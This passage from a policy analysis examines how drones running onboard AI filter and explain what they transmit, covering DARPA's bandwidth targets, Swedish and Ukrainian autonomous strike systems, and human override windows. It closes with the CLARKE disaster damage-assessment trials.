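Power limits also affect the explanations a drone can provide. The prototype by Wang and colleagues uses 2.9 watts, which would meet the minimum but miss the goal, and it did a narrower job. Granted expects bidders to use a low-power stage that always runs and a higher-power stage that runs only rarely. The better software in the second stage would never process what the first stage discards, so it could not explain why the data was discarded.

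### Two megabits into a narrow link

Suppose full video from one drone takes 2 megabits per second. DARPA does not specify this figure, and a different one would change the results in proportion. Decibels express the same reductions on a logarithmic scale, where 10 decibels is a factor of 10, 20 is a factor of 100 and 30 is a factor of 1,000.

| Reduction | What remains per second | Slowest of DARPA's links that can carry it |
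|---|---|---|
| 90% (10 decibels) | 200 kilobits | 1 megabit |
| 95% | 100 kilobits | 100 kilobits, with nothing to spare |
| 99% (20 decibels) | 20 kilobits | 100 kilobits |
| 99.9% (30 decibels) | 2 kilobits | 10 kilobits |
| 99.95% (33 decibels) | 1 kilobit | 1 kilobit, with nothing to spare |

DARPA's main goal tops out at a 99 percent cut in data, which leaves twice as much as a 10-kilobit link can carry. DARPA also sets a stretch goal of 20 to 30 decibels, or 99 to 99.9 percent, for suitable scenes. Even a 30-decibel cut leaves twice as much data as a 1-kilobit link can carry.

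DARPA's targets are compatible because at the two lowest link speeds it asks only for "graceful operation", in which the drone keeps the packets that matter most to the mission. DARPA does not tie the utility figures to a link speed, so a prototype might reach 90 percent utility on a fast link and far less on a slow one.

An average can also hide short periods of heavy demand. A drone might have nothing to report for 50 minutes and then need 200 kilobits per second for 10. Over the hour, it would have cut its data by more than 98 percent, but during those ten minutes a 10-kilobit-per-second link could carry only a twentieth of the data it needs to send.

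The drone in this example records 15 megabytes of video a minute. A 10-kilobit-per-second link can carry 75 kilobytes in that time, enough for twelve 5-kilobyte images and 15 kilobytes of tracks, background and explanations. A 1-kilobit-per-second link can carry 7.5 kilobytes, enough for one image and about twelve 200-byte text records, or 37 records without the image.

Designers therefore have to cut most of the background, then most of the images, then the detailed tracks. A designer who wants to report as many events as possible will cut the last image too, turning the evidence packet into a conclusion-only report. That may be the right choice for general awareness, since 37 positions on a map show more of the battlefield than 12 positions and a thumbnail. But if someone may fire on one of those positions, the thumbnail is more useful than the 25 extra records. DARPA leaves these priorities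 to the mission card and the contractor.

### Checking the reasons for what arrived

DARPA wants operators to be able to audit, at the receiver, why the drone transmitted, suppressed or summarised information. It calls this "a hard requirement" and says this auditability separates the product from black-box neural compression.

For material that the drone did send, the minimum is a confidence figure and a reason code, a short label for the cue that triggered the packet. The system under audit produces both, so if the software mistakes a moving shadow for a person, the code will read "person entering by side door". That label accurately reports what the software computed, even though no one entered.

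Reason codes can still expose some mistakes in how the drone applied the request, which a bare label would hide. An operator may notice that the drone is working from an old card, watching the wrong building or treating delivery vans as a sign of hostile staging. To catch mistakes about what is physically there, operators need other evidence, usually the image crop, which is among the first things dropped on a slow link.

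A code may also give a reason the software didn't use. In a system built from explicit rules, the code can name the rule that fired. In a neural network, a separate component may attach a plausible reason to a choice that depended on something else. DARPA permits either approach, and its minimum requires only that the code be present. Evaluators could test whether the codes are accurate by editing the supposed cue out of a recording and running the software on it again. If the drone still reports people at the side door after they have been edited out, the reason was false.

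### Checking what never arrived

Suppression is harder to audit because the operator has nothing to look at. Granted calls it the failure that matters in a system that decides what a human never sees, and reads the solicitation as requiring a recorded reason for every suppression. DARPA's general description supports that reading, but its table of metrics does not, because both the minimum and the goal for traceability apply to packets the drone has sent. A prototype could apparently meet both without recording anything about what it withheld.

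Some suppression is easy to log. If the software scores a parked van at 31 percent and leaves it out because the card requires 50, it can record the time, place, clause and score in perhaps 20 bytes. A hundred such entries a minute would take about 270 bits per second, which is less than 3 percent of a 10-kilobit link but more than a quarter of a 1-kilobit link. On the slower link, the drone could send a tally ("41 vehicles ignored, normal movement") and keep the full log on board.

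Operators cannot audit a drone's summary unless the drone has kept some of the images behind it. A summary such as "Fourteen people entered by the side door" may be accurate and require far less data to send than the images, but it omits whatever would show whether those people were soldiers or children.

No log can list what the software failed to notice. If the detector missed a bus behind a tank, it produced no candidate, score or decision to record, so the log looks the same as it would if the bus were not there. The only adequate record in this case is the video itself, or a part of it that the selecting software did not choose.

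In an optional extension to several drones, DARPA asks for "semantic de-duplication", so that two aircraft watching the same vehicle do not both use bandwidth to report it. This makes sense on a crowded channel, but it could remove another check, because the second view might have shown that a vehicle reported as a tank was a tractor. A merged packet should at least include how many drones observed the object and whether their identifications differed.

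### Random frames and images on request

The following two checks are suggestions based on the problem of unnoticed material. DARPA does not ask for either, and the figures are illustrative.

The drone could occasionally send a small picture from a random moment, whether or not its software found anything then. The ground station should choose the moments so that the software that selects what to report can't influence them. The table gives the chance that at least one picture falls within an event the drone failed to report, assuming the pictures are 5 kilobytes each and together use a tenth of the link's capacity.

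| Link | Random pictures per hour | Event lasting 20 seconds | Event lasting 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobits per second | 90 | 39% | more than 99% |
| 1 kilobit per second | 9 | 5% | 54% |

These chances are optimistic because they assume that the event is visible in so small a picture and that the operator recognises it. Random pictures therefore work reasonably well for finding a crowd or a field hospital that the software keeps overlooking, but they are likely to miss a child who runs across the road. At 10 kilobits per second, they would use 0.5 percent of the original 2-megabit stream, so they would hardly affect DARPA's reduction figure.

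Reviewing the pictures would, however, take up the attention of an operator who already has packets to read. Ninety pictures an hour is one every 40 seconds, and nearly all of them would be dull. A second person could review them, or the ground station could show more of them when the mission is quiet.

An operator who doubts a report can use its evidence chain to request a specific image, such as the view of the side door at 14:02. This can quickly expose a false report if the drone still has the video and the link lasts long enough to send the image. It will rarely uncover an event the drone missed, because people ask about things that have made them suspicious.

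Both checks work better if the drone keeps its recording, which DARPA's text does not require. At 2 megabits per second, an hour of video takes up 900 megabytes, so a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold about 70 hours. Storage space is therefore not a reason to discard the video, although encoding and writing it also take some power. Once the drone has landed, reviewers can compare the full recording with everything it sent. If the drone is lost, the random pictures at the ground station may be the only surviving evidence of what it did not report.

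### After the September deadline

Applications closed on 23 September 2026. The Defense Logistics Agency's page *Small Business Innovation Programs* lists 22 December 2026 for evaluations and 22 March 2027 for awards, both subject to change. No award was publicly known by early December 2026, consistent with that schedule.

DARPA may fund several proposals on a topic or none, according to its *Phase II Proposal Instructions* (2026), the general rules for companies moving up from an earlier funding phase. The award is small for a military project. Granted lists it as up to $1.5 million for the first 18 months and up to $500,000 for a six-month extension.

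DARPA required applicants to document a working prototype with a measured reduction in data, including at least one task that depends on behaviour or context rather than on the type of object. They also had to show measured power and delay for at least one important component on small hardware. Some applicants presumably have parts of the system running, but that is far short of one module that meets every target at once.

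If the awards come on time, the first integration test with a small drone would follow around March 2028 and the main demonstration around September 2028. DARPA accepts recorded video, simulated links and substitute aircraft, so a prototype could pass both without flying or sending a packet through real jamming.

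## Onboard target selection in Sweden and Ukraine

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. Nobody approved the target during the flight, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The drone belonged to a programme at the Swedish arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors for a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area from the air before it attacks. Scaleout, a company founded by researchers in Uppsala, supplied the software that found and chose the target. The strike attracted wide attention only in September, when states at UN talks argued over human control of such weapons.

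Weapons that find their own targets predate Scaleout's software. TechRadar cites Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, which can attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Harpy can find a military radar by its distinctive signal, whereas Scaleout's software had to recognise vehicles by their appearance.

### What people decided before take-off

People set the mission parameters, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by as a failsafe, and any other manual input was optional, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* adds that the operator could have intervened, but the drone completed the mission alone.

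The order of priority is the parameter that matters most for oversight. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains that the company's software scores every detected object, using criteria that users can change for each mission, and steers towards the one with the highest score. The human therefore made the general decision to attack the most valuable vehicle in the area, and the software determined which vehicle that was.

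A ranking determines which object comes first, but not whether the drone should attack any of them. If the only objects on the range were two tractors that the detector had mistaken for military vehicles, one of them would still rank first. A minimum confidence score would prevent some of these attacks, but not those in which the software gives a mistaken identification a high score.

The target can also change in flight. Scaleout says that if a more valuable target appears, the system can react without an operator. When the camera loses the target, the drone flies to the target's last known position and resumes the pursuit once the software detects it again. On a road with several similar vehicles, the software might pick up a different one. A pilot who looked at the first vehicle and let the attack continue would not have approved either change.

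Scaleout also reports that its position estimates came within 1 to 2 metres of the target's true position. This is the company's own figure, and it covers only location, not identification. A wrong label can also make the position wrong, because the software works out distance from the known size of each type of object. If it mistakes a 4-metre tractor for an 8-metre military vehicle, it will place the tractor about twice as far away as it is. An operator who sees the estimated position jump about as the drone approaches could therefore suspect that the label is wrong, provided that the screen shows the earlier estimates.

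Scaleout's article may not describe the January flight. It covers an "arctic strike demonstration" in Karlskoga at minus 18 degrees, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. The two were probably parts of the same event, because Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, gives the same temperature for the public demonstration with BAE in a TechRadar interview, *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. The targets don't match, however, as Scaleout's article lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, but no engineering vehicle.

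There may have been more than one flight, or the engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of the listed types. Such substitutions are normal on a test range, but this one would mean that the software hit the intended vehicle under an incorrect label.

### Whether the pilot had a link

Press accounts disagree about radio communication during the exercise. TechRadar reports a continuous connection, while Tom's Hardware reports that the mission needed no communication and uses the phrase "zero external comms" in its headline.

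Scaleout's own claims are narrower. On its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the company claims autonomy without external processing or "continuous radio links for flight path adjustment". Its article describes a drone with no network connection and no operator in the loop during the pursuit. Hellander told TechRadar that the perception software ran on board without connectivity.

These statements mostly concern what the software needed, so the pilot may have had a separate control link. A standby pilot could not have intervened without one. Most likely, the pilot's link was open and the targeting software did not use it. Flying a live explosive with no way to stop the drone would also have been strange at an event where the Swedish defence minister joined a panel. But the companies have not confirmed this explanation. Neither of Scaleout's pages mentions the pilot, and TechRadar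 notes that BAE's own release about the event leaves out the strike.

If the link was open, the test did not show what happens when jamming cuts the pilot off. Hellander told TechRadar that a drone that loses its link follows a failsafe that people approved in advance. Depending on the mission, it may return, hold, land or continue a limited task. If an armed drone's limited task includes the attack, the pilot can no longer stop the strike once jamming cuts the link.

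The pilot's job was also easier than it would be in combat. The organisers presumably knew what every object on the range was, so the pilot did not have to work out from a label or a blurred picture whether the software had chosen correctly. The pilot never intervened, so the flight produced no data on how long an intervention takes.

### Two minutes to stop the strike

Reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware. That leaves roughly 120 seconds after the search. The window for an override was probably shorter, since it closed when the drone released the explosive, and the mission time may include flying afterwards.

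The published accounts do not give a link speed or describe any image that the drone sent to the pilot, so the following comparison is hypothetical. It assumes that the software selects a target at 200 seconds and then starts sending pictures over one of DARPA's two slowest links, with the full 120 seconds available. The last two rows assume four candidate vehicles, because checking a ranking requires seeing the rejected vehicles as well as the selected one.

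| Pictures sent | Time left at 10 kilobits per second | Time left at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| One of 5 kilobytes | 116 seconds | 80 seconds |
| One of 50 kilobytes | 80 seconds | None: arrives 280 seconds too late |
| Four of 5 kilobytes | 104 seconds | None: last arrives 40 seconds too late |
| Four of 50 kilobytes | None: last arrives 40 seconds too late | None: last arrives 1,480 seconds too late |

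The operator has to study the picture, decide and send the command in whatever time is left. Eighty seconds is enough to notice that a supposed missile launcher is a bus, but it is not much time to find out whether the people beside a real launcher are soldiers, especially if the operator is also watching other drones.

The drone could send pictures while it is still searching. During 200 seconds of reconnaissance, a 10-kilobit-per-second link could carry five pictures of 50 kilobytes, and a 1-kilobit-per-second link could carry five of 5 kilobytes. An operator could then have looked at most of the candidates before the software made its final choice. But the extra radio traffic would make the drone easier to locate, and a target that appeared in the last few seconds would still get little scrutiny.

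The drone could also wait, since loitering munitions are designed to circle, so the length of the window is partly a choice. For a 50-kilobyte picture to arrive over a 1-kilobit-per-second link, the Swedish drone would have had to delay its attack until at least 600 seconds after the start, nearly twice the length of the actual mission. Waiting uses battery power and gives the enemy time to shoot the drone down or move the vehicle.

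The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, whose drones fly themselves to a set area and orbit there until they receive an instruction to strike targets that the operator has identified. Jamming that blocks this instruction prevents an attack the military wanted, whereas jamming a drone that attacks unless someone stops it can cause an attack that nobody wanted. This seems a strong reason to make waiting the default wherever civilians may be present, even though that default gives the enemy an incentive to jam.

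### What a disconnected node sent afterwards

In June 2026, Scaleout and the Swedish Air Force tested how the company's software handles a lost connection. Tom's Hardware, summarising Scaleout's post, describes two computers on the ground, one at the air base with a stable link and one in an Uppsala laboratory, whose connection the testers first degraded and then cut. TecnoAndroid reports the reverse, that the forward computer lost contact with the laboratory. In both versions the disconnected computer was on the ground, so the test shows little about a drone in flight.

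While offline, the computer went on analysing images at full frame rate and logged its detections locally. Once the connection returned, it sent its backlog in this order:

| Order | Item | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heartbeat | A short signal that the machine is working |
| 2 | Critical alerts | Urgent findings or faults |
| 3 | Drift | Signs that conditions no longer resemble the training images |
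| 4 | Model updates | Changes to the recognition software from local training |
| 5 | Telemetry | Routine measurements and status data |

The order comes from Tom's Hardware, and the descriptions give the usual meanings of the terms. The list does not include raw imagery. An alert could in principle include a small picture, but Scaleout's general policy suggests it would not, since the company promises on its home page that "raw data never leaves the device".

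The alert arrives before the warning that the software may have become unreliable. On a slow link, an operator could therefore act on "missile launcher" before learning that fog had made the images unlike anything in the training set. The gap would hardly matter on a fast link. Attaching the drift warning to each alert would add only a few bytes.

The images stay behind partly to save bandwidth and partly to keep footage private. Scaleout designed its system to send changes to a shared model, so that military units can improve it without showing each other their footage. If one such update were 3 megabytes (an assumed size), sending it at 10 kilobits per second would take 40 minutes, as long as sending sixty 50-kilobyte pictures. A faster link would therefore not automatically give the operator more images to look at, because someone would also have to change the policy on sharing footage.

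Hellander told TechRadar that the software selects frames likely to improve it, such as uncertain detections and unfamiliar objects, and that a person later labels them. This catches mistakes in uncertain detections, but the software would probably not select a tractor that it labels as a tank with high confidence. Including random frames would help here too.

The drone in Scaleout's article records each detection's object type, position in the image, confidence score and time. It shares these records with the ground station and other drones when it has a link, and otherwise stores them. At 30 frames a second and an assumed 50 bytes per record, a single vehicle in view would generate 12 kilobits of records per second, so the drone would have to shorten even this log of conclusions to send it over a 10-kilobit-per-second link.

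Scaleout also keeps a history of every version of its models. SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, carries a description of this history as an "immutable audit trail". Hellander wants users to know which model ran on each drone, what its limits were and who approved it. This would help an investigator find out whether a drone was flying with a faulty update. That is a real concern because Hellander told an interviewer, according to TecnoAndroid, that he would like to release several new versions within a single day. But the version history can't show whether there was a bus next to the target, so the investigator also needs the images.

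### Small models on board and large ones elsewhere

The Swedish drone used a small detection model on a circuit board that hobbyists can buy. A larger model might have judged the scene better, but it would not have fitted on the board. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines this tradeoff. General-purpose AI here means models that can handle many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots.

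| | Small model on the drone | Large model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Too slow for many drone tasks |
| Judgement | Narrow; not equipped for many complex decisions | Can weigh context, but not yet reliably in changing conditions |
| Radio link | Not needed | Needed, so an enemy can jam or exploit it |

GovAI concludes that general-purpose systems cannot yet match human drone operators and advises the American military to keep training large numbers of pilots. It expects militaries to combine the two kinds of model and to field less robust systems where the risks are lower, for example where no civilians or friendly forces are present.

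A large remote model used for oversight depends on the same link as the human operator, because it also needs to receive the picture before it can assess it. When jamming cuts the link, a military that relies on the remote model to check the drone's judgement loses both that check and the operator's. The small model on the drone then decides alone, when mistakes are hardest to correct.

GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones, if current trends hold. The forecast concerns memory and hardware, and GovAI stresses that usefulness in combat also requires better performance and speed. Such a model could check the original image for a red cross or for people near the vehicle without using the radio, which could prevent some bad strikes. The operator would still receive a conclusion, perhaps a longer and more persuasive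 one, but would have no more evidence for it unless the drone also sent the picture.

### Human confirmation in Ukraine

Combat use in Ukraine is mostly less autonomous than the Swedish test. CSIS finds that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage a target entirely on their own. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes the common arrangement, in which a pilot picks an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps heading for it if the link fails. The pilot has seen the target but may have no way to withdraw approval.

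Kate Bondar of CSIS told The Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian. She also suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

That suspicion may also apply to Auterion, an American company that sells software and computing kits for drones. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says that drones with its technology have carried out about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. He says that hundreds of strikes used automatic target recognition. If these are among the 6,000, they make up roughly 3 to 15 percent of the total. The rest may be closer to ordinary guidance towards an object that a pilot has picked.

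Meier also says that a person currently has to confirm any target the AI selects, although a system without this step is technically possible. The value of the confirmation depends on whether the person sees video or only a label, and RTVI's summary does not specify which. It also gives no figure for how often people reject a target, which would help show whether they are checking.

Auterion's public demonstrations tested coordination more than judgement. On a farm in Maryland, an operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away, presumably close enough to see without a drone, and assigned each of five drones a different part of it. The drones, carrying chalk instead of explosives, then flew into the tank's side one after another.

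A test at Camp Blanding in Florida used live warheads. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), which carries the company's announcement, reports that one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets. The Pentagon selected 27 companies for Swarm Forge, its programme for autonomous drone swarms, and a further trial is due in September. RTVI describes the Florida targets as inflatable tanks, which armies use as decoys, so a drone that was good at telling real tanks from fakes should have rejected them. In this test, the operator selected the targets and the software handled the remaining steps.

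According to an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, Auterion's software synchronises the swarm so that if it loses one drone, another automatically takes over its target. An operator who calls off a drone because the target is wrong therefore needs to be sure that the software will not treat the drone as lost and send a replacement. The stop command should apply to the target and to every drone that might attack it.

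A test by the American company Shield AI and the Ukrainian company Iron Belly gave people more to inspect. A scout drone photographed a car from every angle, and a cheap attack drone used the pictures to find the same car, The Kyiv Independent reports. Someone could take their time studying such pictures before launch, but the pictures go out of date. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes, during which the operators did not intervene. It eventually found the car, which had not moved, but a car driving at 36 kilometres an hour could have travelled 12 kilometres in 20 minutes.

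### One transmission a minute

Ukrainian forces have used software from the company Swarmer in combat. A person chooses the target, and the software leaves most of the attack to the drones. In the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. One drone scouts and two carry small bombs. The software works out which bomber attacks and when. Swarmer's chief executive says the company has tested it with up to 25 drones.

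The excerpt says that an operator gives the drones a zone to search and "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator orders the attack after the scout finds a target, or that the operator gives the order in advance. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, supports the first reading, because it describes the operator ordering strikes on targets marked in the scout's video. It doesn't specify whether a person or software marks the targets, but either way the operator has a picture to check the target against.

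The override is weaker because, according to the same article, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, which makes the link harder for an enemy to interfere with. Unless the software makes an exception for aborts, a command to abort a mission has to wait for the next transmission, 30 seconds on average and almost 60 at worst. A bomber flying at an assumed 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in a minute. An operator might see on the scout's video that soldiers in a trench have raised their hands and still be unable to stop the bombs in time.

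Swarmer's system also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. The Decoder reports that it cuts the crew for a strike from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a pilot. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so this is a large part of its appeal. Three people may have enough time to oversee a swarm of three drones, but Swarmer is preparing a test with 100, and they could not watch that many video feeds.

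The three systems leave people with different kinds of control:

| | Swedish test | Auterion, by its own account | Swarmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | Software, using priorities people set | Software or a person; a person confirms | A person, using the scout's video |
| What the person can inspect | Detection records when a link is available; pilot's view not described | Not described | Video from the scout |
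| Override | Standby pilot, probably with an open link | Refusing to confirm; later abort not described | Abort, possibly up to a minute late |
| Record | Detection log on the drone | Not described | Scout's video, if the ground station saves it |

Swarmer's future systems may depend less on the operator's view. According to Electronics For You, the company is working with Lantronix, an electronics manufacturer, on a more powerful onboard computer that could let small drones recognise targets automatically. If the software took over marking targets, the operator could still check each mark against the video, but only while the video kept arriving.

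The software already assesses whether a target has been destroyed. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the bombers, which may carry up to 25 small bombs each, keep attacking until they recognise that it has. The operator approves the target once, and the software's assessment then determines how many bombs follow. If smoke hides a wrecked position and the software classifies it as intact, the bombing may continue for up to a minute before the operator can stop it.

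## Software that judges damage

Analysts traditionally assessed battle damage from photographs, with hours or days to study them. Swarmer's bombers leave this assessment to software, and a swarm's software may have only seconds and a single camera to do it.

### Physical damage, function and the wider system

American military doctrine divides the assessment into three steps, which lead to advice on whether to strike again. Suppose a drone has hit one of two radars that guide an air-defence battery:

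| Step | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | What did the weapon break? | The antenna has a hole in it, but the vehicle is intact |
| Functional damage | Can the target still do its job? | The radar has stopped transmitting |
| Wider target system | What can the enemy still do? | The second radar can guide the missiles alone |
| Advice on another strike | Attack again, and where? | Leave the first radar and attack the second |

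A drone's camera helps most with the first step. For the second, analysts need to know which parts the radar cannot work without, and ideally have a receiver that picks up its transmissions. A lack of transmissions does not prove the radar is disabled, because the crew may have switched it off to make it look that way. The third step requires information about equipment that may be far from the strike.

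Before raids in the Second World War, Allied photo-interpreters and industrial engineers worked out what each part of a factory did, so that they could later estimate lost production from a picture of a collapsed roof. A drone that first detects a target a minute before the strike lacks this information unless someone loaded it beforehand.

### Why "destroyed" is harder to establish than "hit"

A camera can record a hit, but calling a target "destroyed" is a claim about what it will be able to do from now on. A vehicle with a burning tarpaulin may drive away ten minutes later. An attack drone that explodes on impact can't photograph the result, so another aircraft has to stay and look. Smoke and dust are usually thickest in the first minutes, when the swarm needs the assessment.

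Software that labels a working air-defence battery as destroyed can send the next aircraft into its range. Mistaking a destroyed battery for a working one wastes a bomb and endangers anyone who has approached the wreck.

The balance between these errors depends on both the software and how often attacks succeed. The table shows how hypothetical software would assess 100 attacks if it correctly recognised 90 percent of destroyed targets and 80 percent of surviving ones.

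| | 20 targets really destroyed | 70 targets really destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of "destroyed" that are false | 16 of 34 (47%) | 6 of 69 (9%) |
| Reports of "still working" that are false | 2 of 66 (3%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |

The software is identical in both columns. When most attacks fail, nearly half of its "destroyed" reports are wrong, because it has so many surviving targets to misjudge. The two success rates resemble those CSIS reported for Ukrainian drones without and with autonomous navigation, although a successful strike does not always destroy its target. A commander who receives "destroyed, 90 percent" would therefore need to know how often the attacks had been succeeding before deciding how much to trust the report.

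### CLARKE after two hurricanes

Militaries rarely publish how often their damage assessments are wrong, and the best-documented field evidence comes from civilian disasters. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe what they believe was the first use of AI to assess building damage from images taken by drones (small uncrewed aerial systems, or sUAS) during federally declared disasters. Their system, now called CLARKE, assessed 415 buildings in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, using about 18 minutes of computing time.

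A drone team photographs an area and stitches the pictures into one large map. The software then labels every pixel inside known building outlines and adds up the pixel labels to choose one label for each building. A small hole in a large roof could therefore lose out to the intact area around it. The labels come from the Joint Damage Scale, a standard scale for images taken from above:

| Class | What the image has to show |
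|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of flooding, burns or damage to the roof or structure |
| Minor damage | For example, missing roof tiles or some water around the building |
| Major damage | For example, a partly collapsed wall or roof, or signs of flooding all round |
| Destroyed | Complete collapse or submersion, or no building left |
| Un-classified | An outline on the map with no obvious building or debris inside it |

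These classes cover physical damage only. A clinic with an intact roof and no electricity belongs under "no damage", even though it can't treat many patients.

Before the deployment, the researchers tested the software on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that they had left out of its training. It reached a macro F1 score of 0.554, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.175. F1 combines precision and recall, and the macro version weights all five classes equally, so a program can't score well by getting only the most common class right. The software still made many mistakes, and the team inspected all the outputs by hand before emergency managers received them.

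At Dekle Beach, where Hurricane Helene had come ashore, the connection was poor, so the field team shrank its image map to 15 megabytes, with each pixel covering about 25 centimetres of ground. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions* that they judged the resulting damage labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the software on the full-resolution images, 82.6 percent of the labels changed. The researchers could see how coarse the image was, but a manager who received only the labels could not have seen this.

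They also found that some building outlines from the public map did not line up with the buildings in the images. Correcting the outlines changed 39.1 percent of the labels. The two percentages appear to represent 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines they corrected, so the sample is small. They measure how often the software gave the same building different labels, not how often the labels were wrong, since nobody compared these labels with inspections on the ground.

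### What emergency managers did with the labels

The developers had expected emergency managers to want digital map files, but during the response to Debby the operations centre had only one specialist who could work with them, and that person was soon overloaded. For Helene, the developers added spreadsheets and PDFs that listed damage by street address.

A spreadsheet row with an address and the words "major damage" is a conclusion-only report. After the hurricane, the managers reasonably wanted something they could open on an ordinary computer and share with other people. No one was jamming the radio, so this case shows that better links alone would not keep the evidence in front of the person who decides.

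The developers later trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies and were surprised by how little interest the practitioners took in accuracy. They asked only one question about how well the software had performed in tests, and were mostly concerned with fitting the results into their existing routines. Of the 21 who completed a survey, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, eleven answered "maybe" and one answered "no". The lack of interest in accuracy suggests that the people who receive the labels won't catch the mistakes, but it doesn't prove automation bias, because nobody tested whether the practitioners would accept a wrong label.

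### Intact roads labelled as destroyed

A larger trial took place on 19 May 2026 at CURSE'26, a disaster exercise for drone teams in Florida and Missouri. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues ran a newer version of CLARKE on nine image maps containing 320 buildings and 50.5 kilometres of road (*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, 2026). Nearly everything was intact because there had been no disaster.

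For buildings, CLARKE reached a micro F1 score of 0.834. When each building gets exactly one label, this score equals the share of buildings labeled correctly. It isn't comparable with the earlier 0.554, which came from a different model, test and type of average.

The result is less impressive than it looks because only 31 of the 320 buildings showed any damage. A program that labelled every building "no damage" would have been right about 90 percent of the time, assuming the other 289 all belonged in that class. The researchers call the building component mature, partly because it worked in Missouri without extra training, but they describe their evaluation as limited because an exercise with so little damage is a weak test of the model.

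The road component badly overestimated damage. It labelled 35.3 percent of the road length, or almost 18 kilometres, as damaged, when the true figure was about 5 percent, or 2.5 kilometres. In one mission it labelled nearly 80 percent of the road as totally damaged, but that mission covered only 250 metres of road, so the error was about 200 metres. It mislabelled far more road in a mission over a dense urban area, where it marked half of the nearly 23 kilometres as damaged.

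Manzini and colleagues traced the errors mainly to misaligned maps. The line meant to mark the centre of a road sometimes lay beside the road, so the software assessed the verge or the planted strip between the lanes. Shadows, dark tar and overhanging trees also caused false reports of damage. The training images came from places where emergency managers expected to find damage, and none of the training maps showed an entirely undamaged area.

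In CLARKE's workflow, a data manager who understands machine learning examines the results before release. Emergency managers usually have no direct contact with this person or with the drone pilots, and they expect the results to be right. Participants at CURSE'26 said they were satisfied with CLARKE's outputs, although it is unclear whether they had seen the road maps. The researchers warn that releasing the results without human oversight could amount to negligent misrepresentation, a legal wrong for which developers might be liable.

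The software took an average of 3.5 minutes to run on a powerful desktop computer, but uploading an image map took about an hour even with the phone network intact. The researchers therefore want to run the software with the field teams. That would save most of the hour, but the data manager would then have to join the team or check the results without the full images.

### When two cameras give different answers

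Better software can't fully solve the problem, because people also judge damage differently when they work from different images. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared human labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The reviewers who labelled the satellite images never saw the drone images or their labels.

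Many buildings appeared in several satellite images. The drone and satellite labels differed for 29 percent of buildings even when the researchers chose the satellite label that best matched the drone label, and for 32 percent when they chose the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4 percent of the time, so inconsistency among the people labelling the satellite images can't explain most of the disagreement between drone and satellite labels.

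Satellite images led to more "no damage" labels and fewer "minor" and "major" ones than drone images did. Of the buildings labelled "major" from drone images, more than twice as many received a lower label from satellite images as received the same one. A drone pixel covered 2 to 5 centimetres of ground and a satellite pixel 30 centimetres or more, which would make cracks and missing tiles much harder to see in the satellite images.

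The "destroyed" category was the exception, as the two sources produced similar numbers of destroyed buildings. This suggests that a poor image may be enough to recognise total collapse, although the totals could match even if the two lists contained different buildings. On this scale, "destroyed" means that the building has collapsed, burned, flooded completely or vanished. A military vehicle can be beyond repair with its outline intact, so the finding may not apply to the cases that matter most in a swarm attack.

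The researchers had no ground inspections, so they couldn't determine which camera was right. Flood damage inside a house may not appear in either image. The largest earlier comparison they knew of that used ground inspections covered 830 buildings and classed them only as damaged or undamaged.

After Hurricane Laura, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images instead of inspecting houses in person. People mislabelled repairable houses as destroyed, and the houses were demolished. In war, this kind of error usually means that a threat is missed, but here people lost their homes. The agencies involved then rejected remote inspection for future disasters.

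### Sending a map of labels instead of a photograph

*Damage Assessment after Natural Disasters with UAVs* (Hewawiththi, Viduranga and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to shrink damage images before a drone transmits them. One network on the drone assigns every pixel to a class, such as water, tree or building with major damage, to produce a coloured map. A second network then removes the parts of the map that contribute least to the question being asked. A larger model at the ground station receives what remains and answers the question.

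The researchers tested the design on two public collections of drone images taken after hurricanes, and did not fly it. In one test, the model had to classify the damage in a whole scene as superficial, medium or major. In the other, it had to answer questions such as whether a road was flooded.

| | Original image | Reduced map |
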